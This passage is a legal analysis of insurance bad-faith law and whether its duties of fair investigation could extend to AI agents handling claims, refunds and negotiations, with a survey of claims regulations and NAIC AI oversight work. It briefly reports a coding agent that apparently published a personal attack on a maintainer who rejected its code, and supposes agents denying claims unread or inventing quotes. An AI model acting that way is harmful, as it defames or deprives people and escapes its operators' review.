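The example protects an insurer that was both biased and wrong. The institute based it loosely on a 2001 federal decision applying California law. The example is hard to reconcile with *Wilson*, under which courts consider how the insurer reached its position, because it is not clear that an insurer that searched only for fraud reached its position in good faith.

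The institute's approach is also odd in how it treats facts that an insurer discovers after refusing a claim. The insurer may not cite them to show that the refusal was reasonable. But if they show that the policy never covered the loss, the insurer can still use them to defeat the bad-faith claim, because the careless refusal did the policyholder no harm.

Most states reach the same result as the institute, but under different rules. Schwarcz cites *Walker v. Life Insurance Company of North America*, a 2023 Eleventh Circuit decision, for the common rule that a policyholder must at least show that the coverage decision was wrong. Other states are stricter, and treat poor handling only as a further factor or as evidence of what the insurer knew. Schwarcz's example is *Bellville v. Farm Bureau*, in which Iowa's Supreme Court wrote in 2005 that where undisputed evidence creates a genuine dispute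 about fault or the value of an injury, "a court can almost always decide that the claim was fairly debatable". Iowa policyholders still find these suits hard to win. *One house fire, eighteen spreadsheets, zero bad faith* (Santiago, 2026) reports that a couple of months after the Porsche decision, an insurer defeated a suit by Iowa homeowners who had sent it eighteen spreadsheets and received more than $450,000 while the claim was open.

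According to the American Law Institute, Alabama courts make proof somewhat easier for policyholders by letting a jury infer from a bad investigation that the policy covered the loss. The insurer can rebut the inference by proving that there was no coverage or that coverage was reasonably in doubt. In the water-damage example, the insurer would win by pointing to the exclusion.

Washington's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Coventry Associates v. American States* (1998), allowing a policyholder to sue over a bad-faith investigation even though the policy did not cover the loss. The insurer had asked for a rule of "no harm, no foul". The court refused, but it limited damages to what the policyholder had spent on an investigation that the insurer should have done properly. It would not order the insurer to pay the claim or refund part of the premium. The institute fairly observes that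 the ruling still follows the principle that damages should match the harm.

Arizona's courts define the harm more broadly. In *Zilisch*, the court quoted an earlier decision that a policyholder also buys "the additional security of knowing that she will be dealt with fairly". On that view, an unfair investigation deprives her of something she paid for, even if the policy does not cover her loss. Douglas Richmond, a commentator whom the institute quotes with approval, thinks the policyholder bargained only for the benefits. He criticised an Arizona decision against an insurer that had paid the full $10,000 it owed. Arizona's view would be difficult to apply to the kettle buyer, who bought no assurance of fair treatment.

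Policyholders who fail to prove bad faith may have other claims. In a 1992 Wyoming case, State Farm suspected a family of arson and demanded an inventory of their burnt house. The inventory ran to 275 pages, and the family had to state how many cornflakes were left in the box. The court accepted that the insurer had a fairly debatable reason to refuse payment, but held that this did not excuse torts arising from "oppressive and intimidating claim practices". Such claims usually require extreme conduct, so they would seldom help a policyholder whose insurer had merely failed to read the file.

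Insurers still have an incentive to investigate claims even if they are liable only when a refusal was wrong. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims unread, of which 100 are valid. It can be liable only for those 100, but it cannot tell which they are without looking at all 1,000. Enforcement is difficult because each policyholder must first prove that the claim was valid, and few will sue. A regulator that could penalise insurers for refusing claims unread would not have to decide whether the claims were covered.

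### Schwarcz's case for a fair procedure

Schwarcz disputes the premise that a correct refusal does no harm. The argument draws on procedural justice research, much of it by Tom Tyler, which suggests that people care about how an authority treats them as well as what it decides. They consider whether they had a chance to speak and whether the decision-maker was respectful, neutral and trustworthy in its motives. Studies of courts, workplaces, schools and police encounters have found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily if they think the process was fair. An older explanation was that fair procedures tend to produce fair outcomes. Many researchers now think that the treatment itself also matters, because people infer from it how much they count in a group.

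Schwarcz argues that an automated refusal harms the policyholder's dignity because she "has been judged without being seen". It also denies her a voice, since uploading documents to a portal doesn't let her be heard by someone who can respond. It damages a relationship that the insurer sold as a promise of protection, at a time when she may have just lost her home or her health. Secrecy makes these harms worse, because she often cannot find out whether a person considered her claim.

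The research mostly measures how people perceive a procedure. It is good evidence that a policyholder may feel badly treated if she learns that software refused her claim, but weaker evidence that she is injured if she never finds out. If perception were all that mattered, an insurer could solve the problem by hiding its use of software. Schwarcz therefore needs the moral claim that people are entitled to human attention when a company refuses them something important, and surveys can't establish that.

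Attitudes toward AI may also change. Schwarcz acknowledges that millions of people confide in chatbots and that many feel understood, though one experiment found that AI-written replies made people feel less heard when the replies were labeled as AI. The reply to this is that someone who consults a chatbot keeps control of her own life, whereas an insurer has power over what she is owed. That difference explains why the insurer's procedure should be demanding, but it doesn't show that only a person can carry it out.

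Schwarcz also points to a 2018 Supreme Court decision on criminal sentencing. The Court held that a judge's miscalculation of the recommended sentencing range ordinarily warrants correction, even though the judge could impose the same sentence again. The comparison supports a remedy for bad process, but the defendant in that case got only a chance at a new decision. If software denied a policyholder's claim, the equivalent would be a proper review of the claim, which costs much less than tort damages.

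This argument has a different aim from the duties in *Egan* and *Wilson*, which exist mainly to stop insurers from refusing valid claims. If an AI agent contacted the surgeon, weighed the conflicting letters and based its reasons on the file, it would have done the investigation those courts wanted, but Schwarcz would still object that no person had considered the claim. A procedural standard for AI agents must serve one of these aims or both. The case for careful investigation is easier to extend beyond insurance, because a retailer's customer also loses money when an agent ignores the evidence.

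### Price, accuracy and litigation

A stronger duty of fair procedure would cost money, and Schwarcz accepts that premiums might rise, or fall more slowly, but argues that fairer treatment and public confidence may justify the expense. An insurer that alienates policyholders with automated refusals also damages trust in its competitors, so it bears only part of the harm it causes. Schwarcz adds that no insurer seems to advertise cheaper cover in exchange for fully automated decisions. That is weak evidence of what buyers want, since insurers have little reason to advertise how they refuse claims.

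The objection about accuracy is more serious. Software may judge some claims better than people do. Schwarcz cites a 2024 review of experiments to support the point that people working with AI often do worse than the AI alone, because they reject its correct answers. Mandatory human review could therefore make decisions fairer in form but less accurate.

The harm a human reviewer's mistakes can do depends on which decisions people review. Schwarcz suggests that insurers use software to speed up full payments and reserve refusals and reductions for closer attention. If a reviewer sees only proposed refusals and can only uphold them or order payment, a mistake can leave a wrongful refusal in place or pay an invalid claim, but it cannot turn a correct payment into a wrongful refusal. Any loss of accuracy from the review would then fall on the insurer and, through premiums, on other policyholders,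 and no individual would lose a valid claim because of the review.

Litigation is harder to limit. Whether a reviewer exercised real judgement is a question of fact, so courts might need extensive evidence before they could dismiss a weak case, and insurers might settle even when their procedures were sound. Class actions would also become easier, because thousands of people whose claims went through the same software can raise the same questions about it, whereas ordinary bad-faith suits depend on the details of each claim. Even *Coventry*'s modest damages could then add up. If 50,000 policyholders each recovered $100, the insurer would owe $5 million even if no one had proved that any refusal was wrong.

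Schwarcz answers that courts are used to questions like this and could start with the extreme cases, such as reviewers who have no time or authority to disagree. That seems right for insurers that hardly review anything, but it gives little guidance to a company that is trying to comply. Courts also cannot remove the limit set by ERISA, a federal employee benefits law that blocks state bad-faith claims over employer-sponsored health plans, which cover more than 150 million people. Schwarcz's clearest evidence of automated refusals comes from health insurance.

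### Whether software can be reckless

Under *Anderson*, an insurer is liable only if it knows that it lacks a reasonable basis for refusing a claim, or recklessly disregards that fact. The American Law Institute attributes to a company what its employees and agents know. If an AI agent reads a claim, refuses it and sends the letter, there may be no employee who knows anything about that claim. It is also unclear whether the software's "knowledge" would count, because American agency law, as Kolt noted, treats programs as instruments. Read literally, the test favours an insurer that removes people from its claims department, because fewer employees can then know that a refusal is baseless.

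Suppose an AI agent skips the plumber's report because the attachment is too long for it to process. A court could ask what the insurer's staff knew about the software, since asking whether the software forgot the report or ignored it would be fruitless. If the staff had seen it drop long attachments during testing and used it anyway, they disregarded a known risk to every policyholder who sent one. The institute's draft allows this reasoning because it covers an insurer that recklessly remains ignorant. *Zilisch* also relied on company-wide targets and incentives to show what State Farm knew.

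An insurer that knows its system makes errors is not always reckless about each refusal. Suppose tests show that 8% of an agent's refusals are wrong, that the average wrongful refusal costs a policyholder $5,000, and that a reliable human review costs $20. Reviewing 1,000 refusals would cost $20,000 and prevent $400,000 of losses, so declining to review them looks reckless. If only one refusal in 1,000 were wrong, the same $20,000 would prevent a loss of $5,000, and the insurer could reasonably look for a cheaper safeguard. Courts have not adopted such a formula, but the example shows why a plaintiff would want the insurer's test results. Schwarcz's proposal would help plaintiffs who cannot get those results. It would let a court treat automation without meaningful human review as initial evidence of recklessness, which the insurer would then have to answer.

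Buying the software from someone else should not protect the insurer. The institute's researchers found no case rejecting the rule that an insurer remains liable for bad faith by contractors who process its claims. The rule plainly applies to a vendor that decides claims on the insurer's behalf, but less clearly to one that only licenses a program. With a licensed program, the policyholder may need to show what the insurer itself knew or chose not to ask.

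The agent's records could still be evidence against the insurer. If the agent's reasoning trace (the text it writes while working toward an answer) mentions that the plumber's report supports coverage but the refusal letter leaves this out, a court could treat the trace like an adjuster's note in the claim file, as information the insurer had when it refused. The court would not need to decide whether software can know things.

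A legislature or court could avoid most of these problems by following California and asking only whether the insurer's conduct was reasonable. The institute chose a stricter test partly because it feared that the threat of tort damages would push insurers to pay invalid claims. That concern is weaker if the remedy is a fresh review or reimbursement for the policyholder's own investigation. Punitive damages would still require proof of a culpable state of mind among the people who chose, tested and supervised the agent.

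## To whom the duty is owed

An insurer owes the duties described so far to its policyholder, because it sold that person a policy. Most people who deal with someone else's AI agent have bought no such protection from the agent's principal, and many have no contract with the principal. This is the main legal obstacle to extending the doctrine to AI agents. California's courts developed tort liability for bad faith, but they have refused to apply it to employers and to companies that guarantee building work. They have also usually refused to let injured third parties with claims against a policyholder rely on it.

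### Why courts single out insurers

Every contract contains the implied covenant, but breaking it ordinarily leads only to contract damages. In *Foley* (1988), the Supreme Court of California applied that limit to employment, so a dismissed employee cannot get tort damages for breach of the covenant. The Supreme Court of California's *Jonathan Neil & Assoc. v. Jones*, a 2004 decision, repeats the three reasons *Foley* gave for treating insurers differently:

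- A policyholder cannot find another insurer to pay for a loss that has already happened, whereas a dismissed employee can look for another job.
- An insurer sells protection against economic harm, which the court called a "quasi-public" service. An employer sells its staff nothing of the kind.
- An insurer saves money by refusing a claim, whereas an employer usually gains by keeping good employees.

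In *Cates v. Talbot* (1999), the Supreme Court of California considered a business much closer to insurance. A surety company issues a performance bond, which promises a property owner that the surety will take responsibility if the builder fails to finish the work. California's Insurance Code lists suretyship as a class of insurance, but the court still refused to allow tort damages for bad faith. An owner can insist on the terms of the bond, hold back part of the builder's pay, hire a replacement and sue the original builder. Most policyholders have to accept the insurer's standard terms and, after a loss, can seek payment only from the insurer.

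A liability insurer controls the defence, as Justice Roth stressed in his *Gruenberg* dissent, and that control also gives it better information. Under the *Restatement of the Law of Liability Insurance § 10* (2019), the insurer can normally receive what the defence lawyer knows about the case, apart from some confidential information. It then makes the settlement decision with fuller knowledge than the policyholder, who may lose a house over it.

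### Deciding as if the whole loss were its own

The rule of equal consideration is easiest to apply to settling lawsuits. Suppose a driver has a liability policy with a limit of $100,000. An injured person offers to settle for $100,000. If the case goes to trial, there is a 40% chance of a $500,000 verdict and a 60% chance that the driver owes nothing. This example ignores the cost of the trial.

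The insurer pays at most $100,000 after a trial, so refusing the offer costs it an average of 0.4 × $100,000 = $40,000. Accepting costs it $100,000, so an insurer that considers only its own money will refuse. But the driver would owe the remaining $400,000 of a verdict, an average loss of 0.4 × $400,000 = $160,000. The expected judgment is the sum of the two, $200,000, twice the offer, so an insurer that had to pay the whole judgment would accept.

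This is the test from *Crisci*, which lawyers call the "disregard the limits" rule. The American Law Institute's proposed final draft, published in the ALI Adviser's *The Insurer's Duty to Make Reasonable Settlement Decisions*, also adopts it. An insurer that breaks the rule is liable for the part of the judgment above the limit, which in the example is the driver's $400,000.

Equal consideration demands less than the undivided loyalty of a trustee, who must act for the beneficiary and not for personal gain. An insurer with a trustee's duty would accept any offer within the limit if the driver faced any risk at all, because settling costs the driver nothing. The example gives three different thresholds:

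| Whose losses the insurer counts | When it accepts the $100,000 offer |
|---|---|
| Only its own | Never, unless a verdict against the driver is certain |
| Its own and the driver's, equally | When the chance of a $500,000 verdict is above 20% |
| Only the driver's | When there is any chance of a $500,000 verdict |

If the chance were 10%, the expected judgment would be $50,000, and the insurer could reasonably go to trial even though the driver would prefer to settle. Under the draft, as in *Wilson*, hindsight does not count, so a later $500,000 verdict would not by itself make the decision unreasonable.

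The Supreme Court of California has not always described the calculation so clearly. In *Johansen v. California State Auto. Assn. Inter-Ins. Bureau* (1975), it wrote that an insurer must act as though it alone were liable, but also that the question is whether the judgment is "likely to exceed" the offer. A 40% chance is not "likely" in the ordinary sense, so an insurer could cite that phrase to justify refusing the $100,000 offer. The institute's draft avoids this problem by weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

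The ambiguity made no difference in *Johansen*. The policy limit and the settlement offer were both $10,000, and the insurer conceded that a larger judgment was virtually certain. The judgment was $33,889.30. The insurer had refused to settle because it mistakenly believed that the policy did not cover the accident. The court held that this belief was no defence, even though it was honest. The insurer could have settled, reserved its right to contest coverage, and sought repayment from its policyholders if it turned out to be right.

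The duty to settle is stricter than the rules for policyholders' own claims, where a reasonable dispute over coverage usually protects the insurer. According to a comment in the institute's torts draft, which ACCC (2023) circulated, the duty is "peculiar to liability insurance" and a breach requires only unreasonable conduct. Anyone who applies the duty to AI agents is borrowing from an unusual area of law.

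When deciding whether to settle, the insurer must consider only what the lawsuit could cost itself and its policyholder, and ignore its interest in discouraging other claimants or reducing its payouts overall. An AI agent instructed to keep average settlements low would be weighing an interest that the insurer must ignore.

The institute's draft also lets a jury in a close case consider whether the insurer investigated, asked the defence lawyer for an estimate, and told the policyholder about the offer, because it may be hard to judge years later what the offer was worth. In one illustration, with the same figures as the example above, the claimant allows 60 days to accept $100,000, and the insurer refuses immediately without a reasonable investigation. After a $500,000 verdict, the jury may infer that the refusal was unreasonable, but it does not have to. If it finds that the offer was too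 high and that the claimant would not have accepted a reasonable amount, the insurer does not owe the excess.

Good procedure does not guarantee that an insurer will avoid liability either. In another illustration, a claimant with a 30% chance of winning about $150,000 offers to settle for $45,000, the expected value of the case. An experienced adjuster makes every reasonable effort to understand the lawsuit, honestly believes that the claimant will take $35,000, and counteroffers that amount. The case goes to trial and ends in a $175,000 judgment, but the policy limit is $75,000. A jury could still hold the insurer liable for refusing the $45,000 offer.

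In *Egan*, the court extended equal consideration to policyholders' own claims, but the settlement calculation does not help decide them. If a policyholder claims $10,000 for water damage, whatever the insurer pays is its loss and the policyholder's equal gain, so their combined total is the same whether it pays or refuses. Equal weight could instead apply to mistakes, so that wrongly refusing $10,000 counts as heavily as wrongly paying it. The insurer would then have to look as hard for reasons to pay as for reasons to refuse. Many of the disputes that businesses give to AI agents, such as those over refunds and unpaid invoices, also divide a fixed sum, so this version of the rule is more relevant to them than the settlement calculation.

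### The injured outsider

An insurer's duty to settle protects the insured driver, not the person the driver hit. In the Supreme Court of California's *Murphy v. Allstate Ins. Co.* (1976), Laurie Murphy had sued Pollard, whom Allstate insured for up to $25,000, over the death of her nine-year-old son. Allstate rejected settlement offers of $23,500 and $25,000, and Murphy won a judgment that was later reduced to $42,000. Allstate paid up to the policy limit, and she sued it for the rest.

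The court ruled unanimously against Murphy. It pointed out that an injured person usually benefits when an insurer breaches this duty, because a trial can produce a judgment above the policy limit. Murphy had already received as much as her highest demand and still held a judgment against Pollard for the balance. She could collect that balance only if Pollard could pay it, but the court was deciding whom the duty was meant to protect. It cited an earlier case in which the policyholder had died leaving only the insurance policy. A judgment above the limit could not hurt him or his heirs, so the insurer had no duty to settle.

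An outsider can still enforce the duty indirectly. The policyholder may transfer the claim against the insurer to the injured person, usually in exchange for a release from the rest of the judgment. Muriel Johansen sued on a claim transferred this way. The policyholder cannot transfer claims for emotional distress or punitive damages, and has no claim to transfer unless the insurer wronged the policyholder.

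In *Royal Globe* (1979), the Supreme Court of California also allowed injured people to sue insurers directly under a state law against unfair claims practices, once their case against the policyholder had ended. The court overruled that decision for future cases in *Moradi-Shalal v. Fireman's Fund Insurance Companies* (1988). Parvaneh Moradi-Shalal had been in a car accident in July 1983. Her lawyers wrote to the other driver's insurer in April 1984, received no reply, and wrote again in June. She settled in September, reportedly for $1,800 less than she had first asked, then sued the insurer over its conduct and demanded $750,000 in punitive damages.

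The court concluded that the legislature had not meant to create such a lawsuit. It noted that courts in 17 of the 19 other states to consider the question had rejected private suits under similar laws. The other two allowed them, but not for a single violation. These 1988 figures do not describe the law today. The court also relied on commentators who predicted repeated lawsuits, inflated settlements and higher premiums, although it admitted it could not verify all their observations.

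Most of those commentators also objected that a direct duty to the injured person gives the insurer a conflict of interest. An insurer cannot defend a driver against a claimant while giving both people's interests equal weight. This is a strong argument against divided loyalty, but a much weaker one against a duty to answer the claimant's letters or read the enclosed medical records, since doing so would rarely harm the driver.

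*Moradi-Shalal* left the rules on unfair claims practices in force. The Insurance Commissioner could still punish insurers that broke them, and injured people could still sue for fraud or the infliction of emotional distress. The legislature could also create a private right to sue. The decision is therefore compatible with requiring a minimum procedure for the benefit of outsiders, if a regulator enforces it or a legislature authorises the lawsuits.

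### Bargaining at arm's length

Two parties negotiating a new contract owe each other little beyond honesty. Suppose an AI agent is buying office chairs for a company that would pay up to $200 each. The agent may offer $150 without disclosing that limit, but it may not invent a competing quote of $140. Kolt cites a leading treatise for the rule that an agent must be honest with third parties as well as with its principal.

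A careless falsehood is harder to deal with. The purchasing agent might misread another supplier's price list and report the $140 quote without anyone intending to deceive. Negligent misrepresentation covers some careless statements, but only if a business supplies false information to guide someone else, fails to take reasonable care, and causes a loss to a person who justifiably relied on the information (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). A chair supplier will struggle to show that a buyer's haggling was meant as guidance or that relying on it was reasonable.

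Bullivant's *California Court of Appeal Allows Insured to Sue Adjuster Personally* describes a ruling that an adjuster personally owes policyholders accurate information because of the special relationship between insurer and insured. A duty not to mislead can therefore bind someone whom the covenant of good faith does not, such as the adjusting firm in *Gruenberg*. If software does the adjusting, the duty would have to fall on the company that uses it.

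A contract between the parties includes an implied covenant of good faith, but breaching it is seldom a tort. In *Rogoff v. Grabowski* (1988), the California Court of Appeal repeated the state Supreme Court's warning against extending tort liability from special relationships to ordinary commercial contracts. The freelance designer who is owed $3,000 could argue that the company broke the covenant by inventing complaints about the work. Even if the designer won, the damages would probably be close to $3,000.

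### Four kinds of counterparty

The features that distinguish insurance provide a way to sort the people an AI agent deals with. The table shows the usual position under the California cases, though particular statutes may give someone more protection.

| Counterparty | Relationship with the principal | Ability to go elsewhere | What the principal owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | Bought protection on standard terms | None for a loss that has already happened | Equal consideration and a reasonable investigation, with tort damages for bad faith |
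| Customer with a contractual claim | Has a contract, often on standard terms | Can buy from another company, but cannot get the refund there | Performance and good faith, usually with contract damages only |
| Rival negotiator | None yet | Can usually refuse the deal | Honesty |
| Stranger | None | Often none, and may not know about the agent | Whatever general law requires, such as not publishing defamatory falsehoods |

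The customer with a contractual claim is the hardest to classify. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a kettle. The customer accepted the retailer's terms, the retailer's agent decides the claim, and no other shop will refund the purchase. In those respects the customer resembles a policyholder, although the sum is small and the purchase was not insurance. The retailer also has some reason to treat customers well, because it wants them to return, much as an employer wants to keep good staff. An agent instructed only to minimise refunds would ignore this.

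The resemblance grows with the amount at stake. Suppose an online marketplace's fraud-detection agent withholds $40,000 from a small seller. The seller accepted standard terms, the marketplace holds most of the evidence, and no other company will pay the money. The seller may go out of business while waiting. Even so, *Cates* suggests that a California court would allow only contract damages. The court in that case quoted with approval a ruling that a breach of contract does not become a tort merely because it harms the other party's business. A legislature that wanted to extend insurers' duties could reasonably start with cases like this one.

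A stranger may be even more vulnerable than a policyholder but has no contract in which a court could find an implied promise. Yao describes a case from February 2026 in which a software maintainer rejected a coding agent's contribution. According to the maintainer, the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. The operator had reportedly given the agent broad freedom and did not review the post. Defamation law may help the maintainer, but it gives him no right to have the agent consider his side before it acts.

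### Loyalty to the principal

Equal consideration also appears to conflict with agency law. Kolt explains that an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit and may not support an adverse party in a transaction connected with its work. Kolt worries mainly that AI agents, which profit-seeking companies build, may not be loyal even to their users. Kolt therefore discusses proposals that AI agents put users' interests ahead of other people's, and that the law might presume disloyalty unless an agent can explain how its actions helped the user. A refund agent could rebut that presumption by reporting that each refusal saved $90, but this would not show whether the customer was owed the money.

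There is a good case against requiring loyalty to both sides. Few companies would use a negotiator that valued the other side's money as highly as their own. In a dispute over a fixed sum, an agent that weighted both sides equally would have no basis for choosing an offer, since every division has the same total value. Agency law allows one agent to act for two principals in the same transaction only if both appoint it, and a customer seeking a refund has not appointed the retailer's agent.

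However, an agent can investigate a claim fairly without being loyal to the claimant. An insurer already owes its policyholder a reasonable investigation, so software that reads the plumber's report is carrying out the insurer's own duty. Loyalty also does not require an agent to help its principal avoid a debt, because agents have to follow only lawful instructions. The same reasoning applies to a retailer that owes refunds for broken goods, but not to the chair negotiation. The buyer there owes the supplier no particular price, so an agent that searched for reasons to pay more would be working against its principal.

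Yao takes a different approach and places the duty on the companies that develop AI agents. Under the proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard, an agent would have to:

- describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it, including actions that affect third parties;
- show its sources and its uncertainty when it gives advice that someone may rely on;
- check during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goals, for example by verifying sources before it makes factual claims;
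- keep tamper-evident records of its instructions, actions and approvals.

These steps would give outsiders some protection. If the coding agent had needed confirmation, its operator would have seen the attack on the maintainer before publication. But the confirmation comes from the user, who may want the harmful result. A retailer asked to approve the refusal of a valid refund can approve it. Yao partly addresses this by arguing that a user's general permission should not excuse an agent that fabricates defamatory claims. The standard still would not require an agent to look for evidence in the other side's favour, although *Egan* requires this of an insurer.

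One advantage of placing the duty on developers is that negligence and product liability do not require a contract, so they can protect strangers whom the implied covenant cannot. Yao also points to AB 316, a California law that stops companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence. Even so, an injured person must still show that the company owed a duty and broke it.

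## Statutes and regulations on claims handling

Courts decide case by case, and only after a dispute, whether an insurer's investigation was reasonable. Legislatures and insurance regulators have turned parts of the reasonableness standard into lists of duties, some with deadlines in days, that apply whether or not anyone sues. These lists are more useful than the word "reasonable" to someone designing an AI claims agent.

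### The model act

American insurance regulation is mostly state law. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the states' chief insurance regulators, drafts model laws that legislatures can adopt, change or ignore. The NAIC put its claims rules into a broader model act on unfair trade practices in 1972 and moved them into a separate one, Model 900, in 1990. Most states have adopted at least part of Model 900, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Unfair Claim Settlement Practices Act* (2025). *A Roadmap for 50 States* (Backus and Woodrow, 2021) says that almost every state has some law on fair claims handling, usually based on the NAIC's drafts.

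The act's list of unfair practices includes:

- refusing to pay a claim without a reasonable investigation;
- failing to adopt and implement reasonable standards for investigating and settling claims promptly;
- failing to acknowledge communications about a claim with reasonable promptness;
- failing to accept or deny coverage within a reasonable time after finishing the investigation;
- failing to explain promptly and accurately why the insurer refused a claim or offered a compromise.

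The requirements still depend mostly on what "reasonable" means. But unlike anything in *Egan* or *Wilson*, the duty to adopt standards covers the company's procedure as a whole. An AI agent's instructions, tools and limits largely put that procedure in writing, so a regulator could examine them before the agent denies any claims.

McGuireWoods, a law firm writing for policyholders, argues that an insurer may fail its duties if it cannot explain a decision because an opaque algorithm made it. If this means the insurer must explain how the software works internally, it probably asks too much. The act requires the insurer to give the basis for the refusal, which it can do by identifying the evidence and the policy wording. Showing that the software relied on that evidence is harder.

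### One breach or a general practice

Under the model act, a listed practice is improper only if the insurer commits it flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the act, or so often that it indicates a general business practice. One careless refusal usually meets neither condition. The state's insurance commissioner enforces the act through investigations and sanctions (Claims Journal, 2011).

The frequency test may be easier to meet when software handles the claims, because an agent that drops long attachments does so on every claim that includes one. A human adjuster who ignores them affects only that adjuster's claimants, and the company can blame the individual. A regulator could also reproduce the agent's error with a few test claims.

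California sets a lower threshold. Its regulations treat a single knowing violation as an unfair practice, and "knowing" includes constructive knowledge, meaning what the law presumes the insurer knew. A California appeals court upheld both rules in a 2018 dispute with the health insurer PacifiCare. The rules avoid some of the difficulty of deciding what software knows, because a regulator can ask what the insurer should have known about the software.

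The commissioner can fine an insurer up to $5,000 for each act, or $10,000 if the act was willful. A law signed in September (GovBuddy, *SB 876*, 2026) doubles these maximums for violations related to a state of emergency, starting in January 2028. It also lets the commissioner order restitution for a claimant's direct financial loss.

Suppose an agent refuses 1,000 claims without reading the evidence. If the commissioner counts each refusal as a separate act, the maximum ordinary fine is $5 million, even if the policies covered none of the losses. But the commissioner has discretion over what counts as one act, and the statute treats all inadvertent errors in "servicing" a policy as a single act. An insurer would argue that a software fault falls within that exception, which would reduce the maximum to $5,000.

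### Who can sue

Model 900 is expressly not intended to create a private right to sue. California's Supreme Court held in *Moradi-Shalal* that the state's own statute creates no such right, and the 2026 law repeats that its penalties don't either. The governor vetoed a companion bill that, according to GovBuddy's *SB 878* (2026), would have made insurers that missed deadlines on fire claims pay the policyholder interest and attorney's fees.

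A policyholder who sues for bad faith can still use the regulations, because California courts allow a breach as evidence that the insurer acted unreasonably. Pasich cites *Egan*, *Wilson* and the regulation requiring a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" as support for the same duty.

Washington's Insurance Fair Conduct Act lets policyholders sue over an unreasonable denial and allows courts to triple their damages. But the state Supreme Court held in 2017 that breaking a claims regulation does not by itself support a suit under the act. Policyholders must give notice before they sue, and the state's Office of the Insurance Commissioner reports that these notices have increased while the number of car and home claims has stayed about the same. The office thinks the increase may indicate violations, though lawyers may also have become quicker to send notices. It is considering new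 claims rules, partly because of changes in technology.

### Deadlines and reasons in California

*Duties upon Receipt of Communications*, in the California Code of Regulations, requires an insurer to acknowledge a claim, provide forms and reasonable assistance, and begin any necessary investigation within 15 calendar days after notice of the claim. The insurer must also reply within 15 days to any communication from a claimant that calls for a response. This second duty extends to injured third parties, who cannot rely on the implied covenant, but it ends once the claimant gives notice of legal action.

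The next deadline starts when the claimant submits proof of the claim. The insurer then has 40 calendar days to accept or deny it, in whole or in part, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Guide for Adjusting Property Claims in California After a Major Disaster* (2026). An insurer that needs longer must explain in writing what further information it requires and send an update every 30 days. If a homeowner reports a fire on June 1 and submits proof on June 20, the insurer must acknowledge the claim by June 16 and decide it, or explain the delay, by July 30. Some claims, including those on disability policies, are exempt from the 40-day limit.

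A written denial must list every ground, with the facts and law behind each one. If the insurer relies on an exclusion, it must explain how the exclusion applies to the claim. The denial must also tell the claimant that the Department of Insurance can review the decision. Under this rule, Le's letter in *Wilson* needed to give the facts behind his conclusion that $20,000 fully compensated Wilson.

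The duty to give reasons covers only grounds the insurer knows about at the time, and the insurer may withhold information that would alert a claimant to a fraud investigation. When the insurer refuses a third party's claim, it must do so in writing but need not list its reasons.

Other states set different deadlines. The Alaska Administrative Code's *Standards for prompt, fair, and equitable settlements* allows 15 working days (about three weeks) after proof of loss. The Kansas Insurance Department publishes the same limit and gives insurers 30 days from notice of a claim to complete a normal investigation. The text published by the Oklahoma Insurance Department (2019) allowed 45 business days (about nine weeks).

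Deadlines also give insurers some of the certainty that Justice Hecht wanted. A Delaware policyholder sued for bad faith on day 18 of a 30-day period for handling an injury claim, after the insurer asked for documents. The court held that the request was not a denial (Santiago, 2026, *Bad faith suit filed on day 18 collapses in Delaware court*).

Software, however, can easily meet these deadlines. An agent that denies a claim four seconds after receiving it complies with all of them. The rules set a maximum time but no minimum, presumably because their drafters worried about slow adjusters. Meeting the deadlines does not show that the agent conducted a thorough, fair and objective investigation, but the regulations give examiners another way to check.

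### A file that an examiner can follow

California requires an insurer to keep all documents, notes and work papers that reasonably pertain to a claim. The file must be detailed enough that "pertinent events and the dates of the events can be reconstructed", according to the California Code of Regulations' *File and Record Documentation*, and that an examiner can determine what the insurer did. The insurer must record when it received, processed and sent every material document, and keep files for the current year and the previous four. A similar New Hampshire rule, which Counsel Stack reproduces, specifically lists adjusters' logs, inspection reports, medical records and valuation worksheets.

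Suppose an AI agent opens a plumber's report, skips the last six pages, searches the policy for exclusions and drafts a letter refusing the claim. A file containing only the report and the letter would make it look as though the agent had considered the whole report. A log of the pages it opened would reveal the omission. The wording of California's 1992 regulation arguably requires such a log, because skipping the pages is one of the insurer's actions on the claim, but the regulation does not mention software.

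It is less clear whether the agent's reasoning trace counts as a note or work paper. An adjuster's handwritten notes would count, which favours including the trace. An insurer could reply that the trace is temporary processing, closer to an adjuster's unspoken thoughts. The regulation requires a record of events and actions, but not a separate record of how the insurer weighed the evidence. A rule for AI agents would need to settle this, because examiners inspect samples of claim files and would have little more than the agent's final explanation if the insurer deleted traces immediately.

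### Rules written for insurers' AI

The NAIC confirmed in a model bulletin in December 2023 that these duties also apply when insurers use AI. A bulletin explains how a regulator interprets existing law and does not create new offences. In this one, the NAIC expects each insurer to have a written programme for governing its AI systems, with testing, supervision of vendors and records that examiners can request. Insurers should have stronger controls where a system could do consumers more harm, and should also consider how far people take part in the final decision when setting those controls.

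*NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026) reports that about half the states had adopted the bulletin in full or in part by April 2026. The bulletin does not specify what evidence a system must seek before it refuses a claim, or which refusals a person must review. In May 2025, the NAIC asked for comments on whether to write a model law on AI, according to Mondaq's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*.

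Regulators have since been developing a standard set of questions, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Twelve states, including California, Colorado and Florida, began testing it in March 2026. Mondaq's *What to Do If You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* lists four parts, which cover how much an insurer uses AI, how it governs the systems, the details of high-risk systems, and the data behind them. In August, the NAIC's working group aimed to adopt a final version at its fall meeting. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* notes that the supplement is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. It can help an examiner discover that an agent refuses claims automatically, but it does not make that practice unlawful.

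The NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) minutes record more specific suggestions from Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength. For AI agents, Imsirovic would look for tested permissions, logs that let the company reconstruct each action, a way to stop the system and return it to a safe state, and a person with authority to override it. A company should also be able to show a case in which someone challenged or changed a result. These were points for discussion, not rating criteria. Imsirovic said that insurers usually answer questions about governance by saying that a human is involved, but had not seen much documentation. Most insurers' uses of AI agents were still early pilots.

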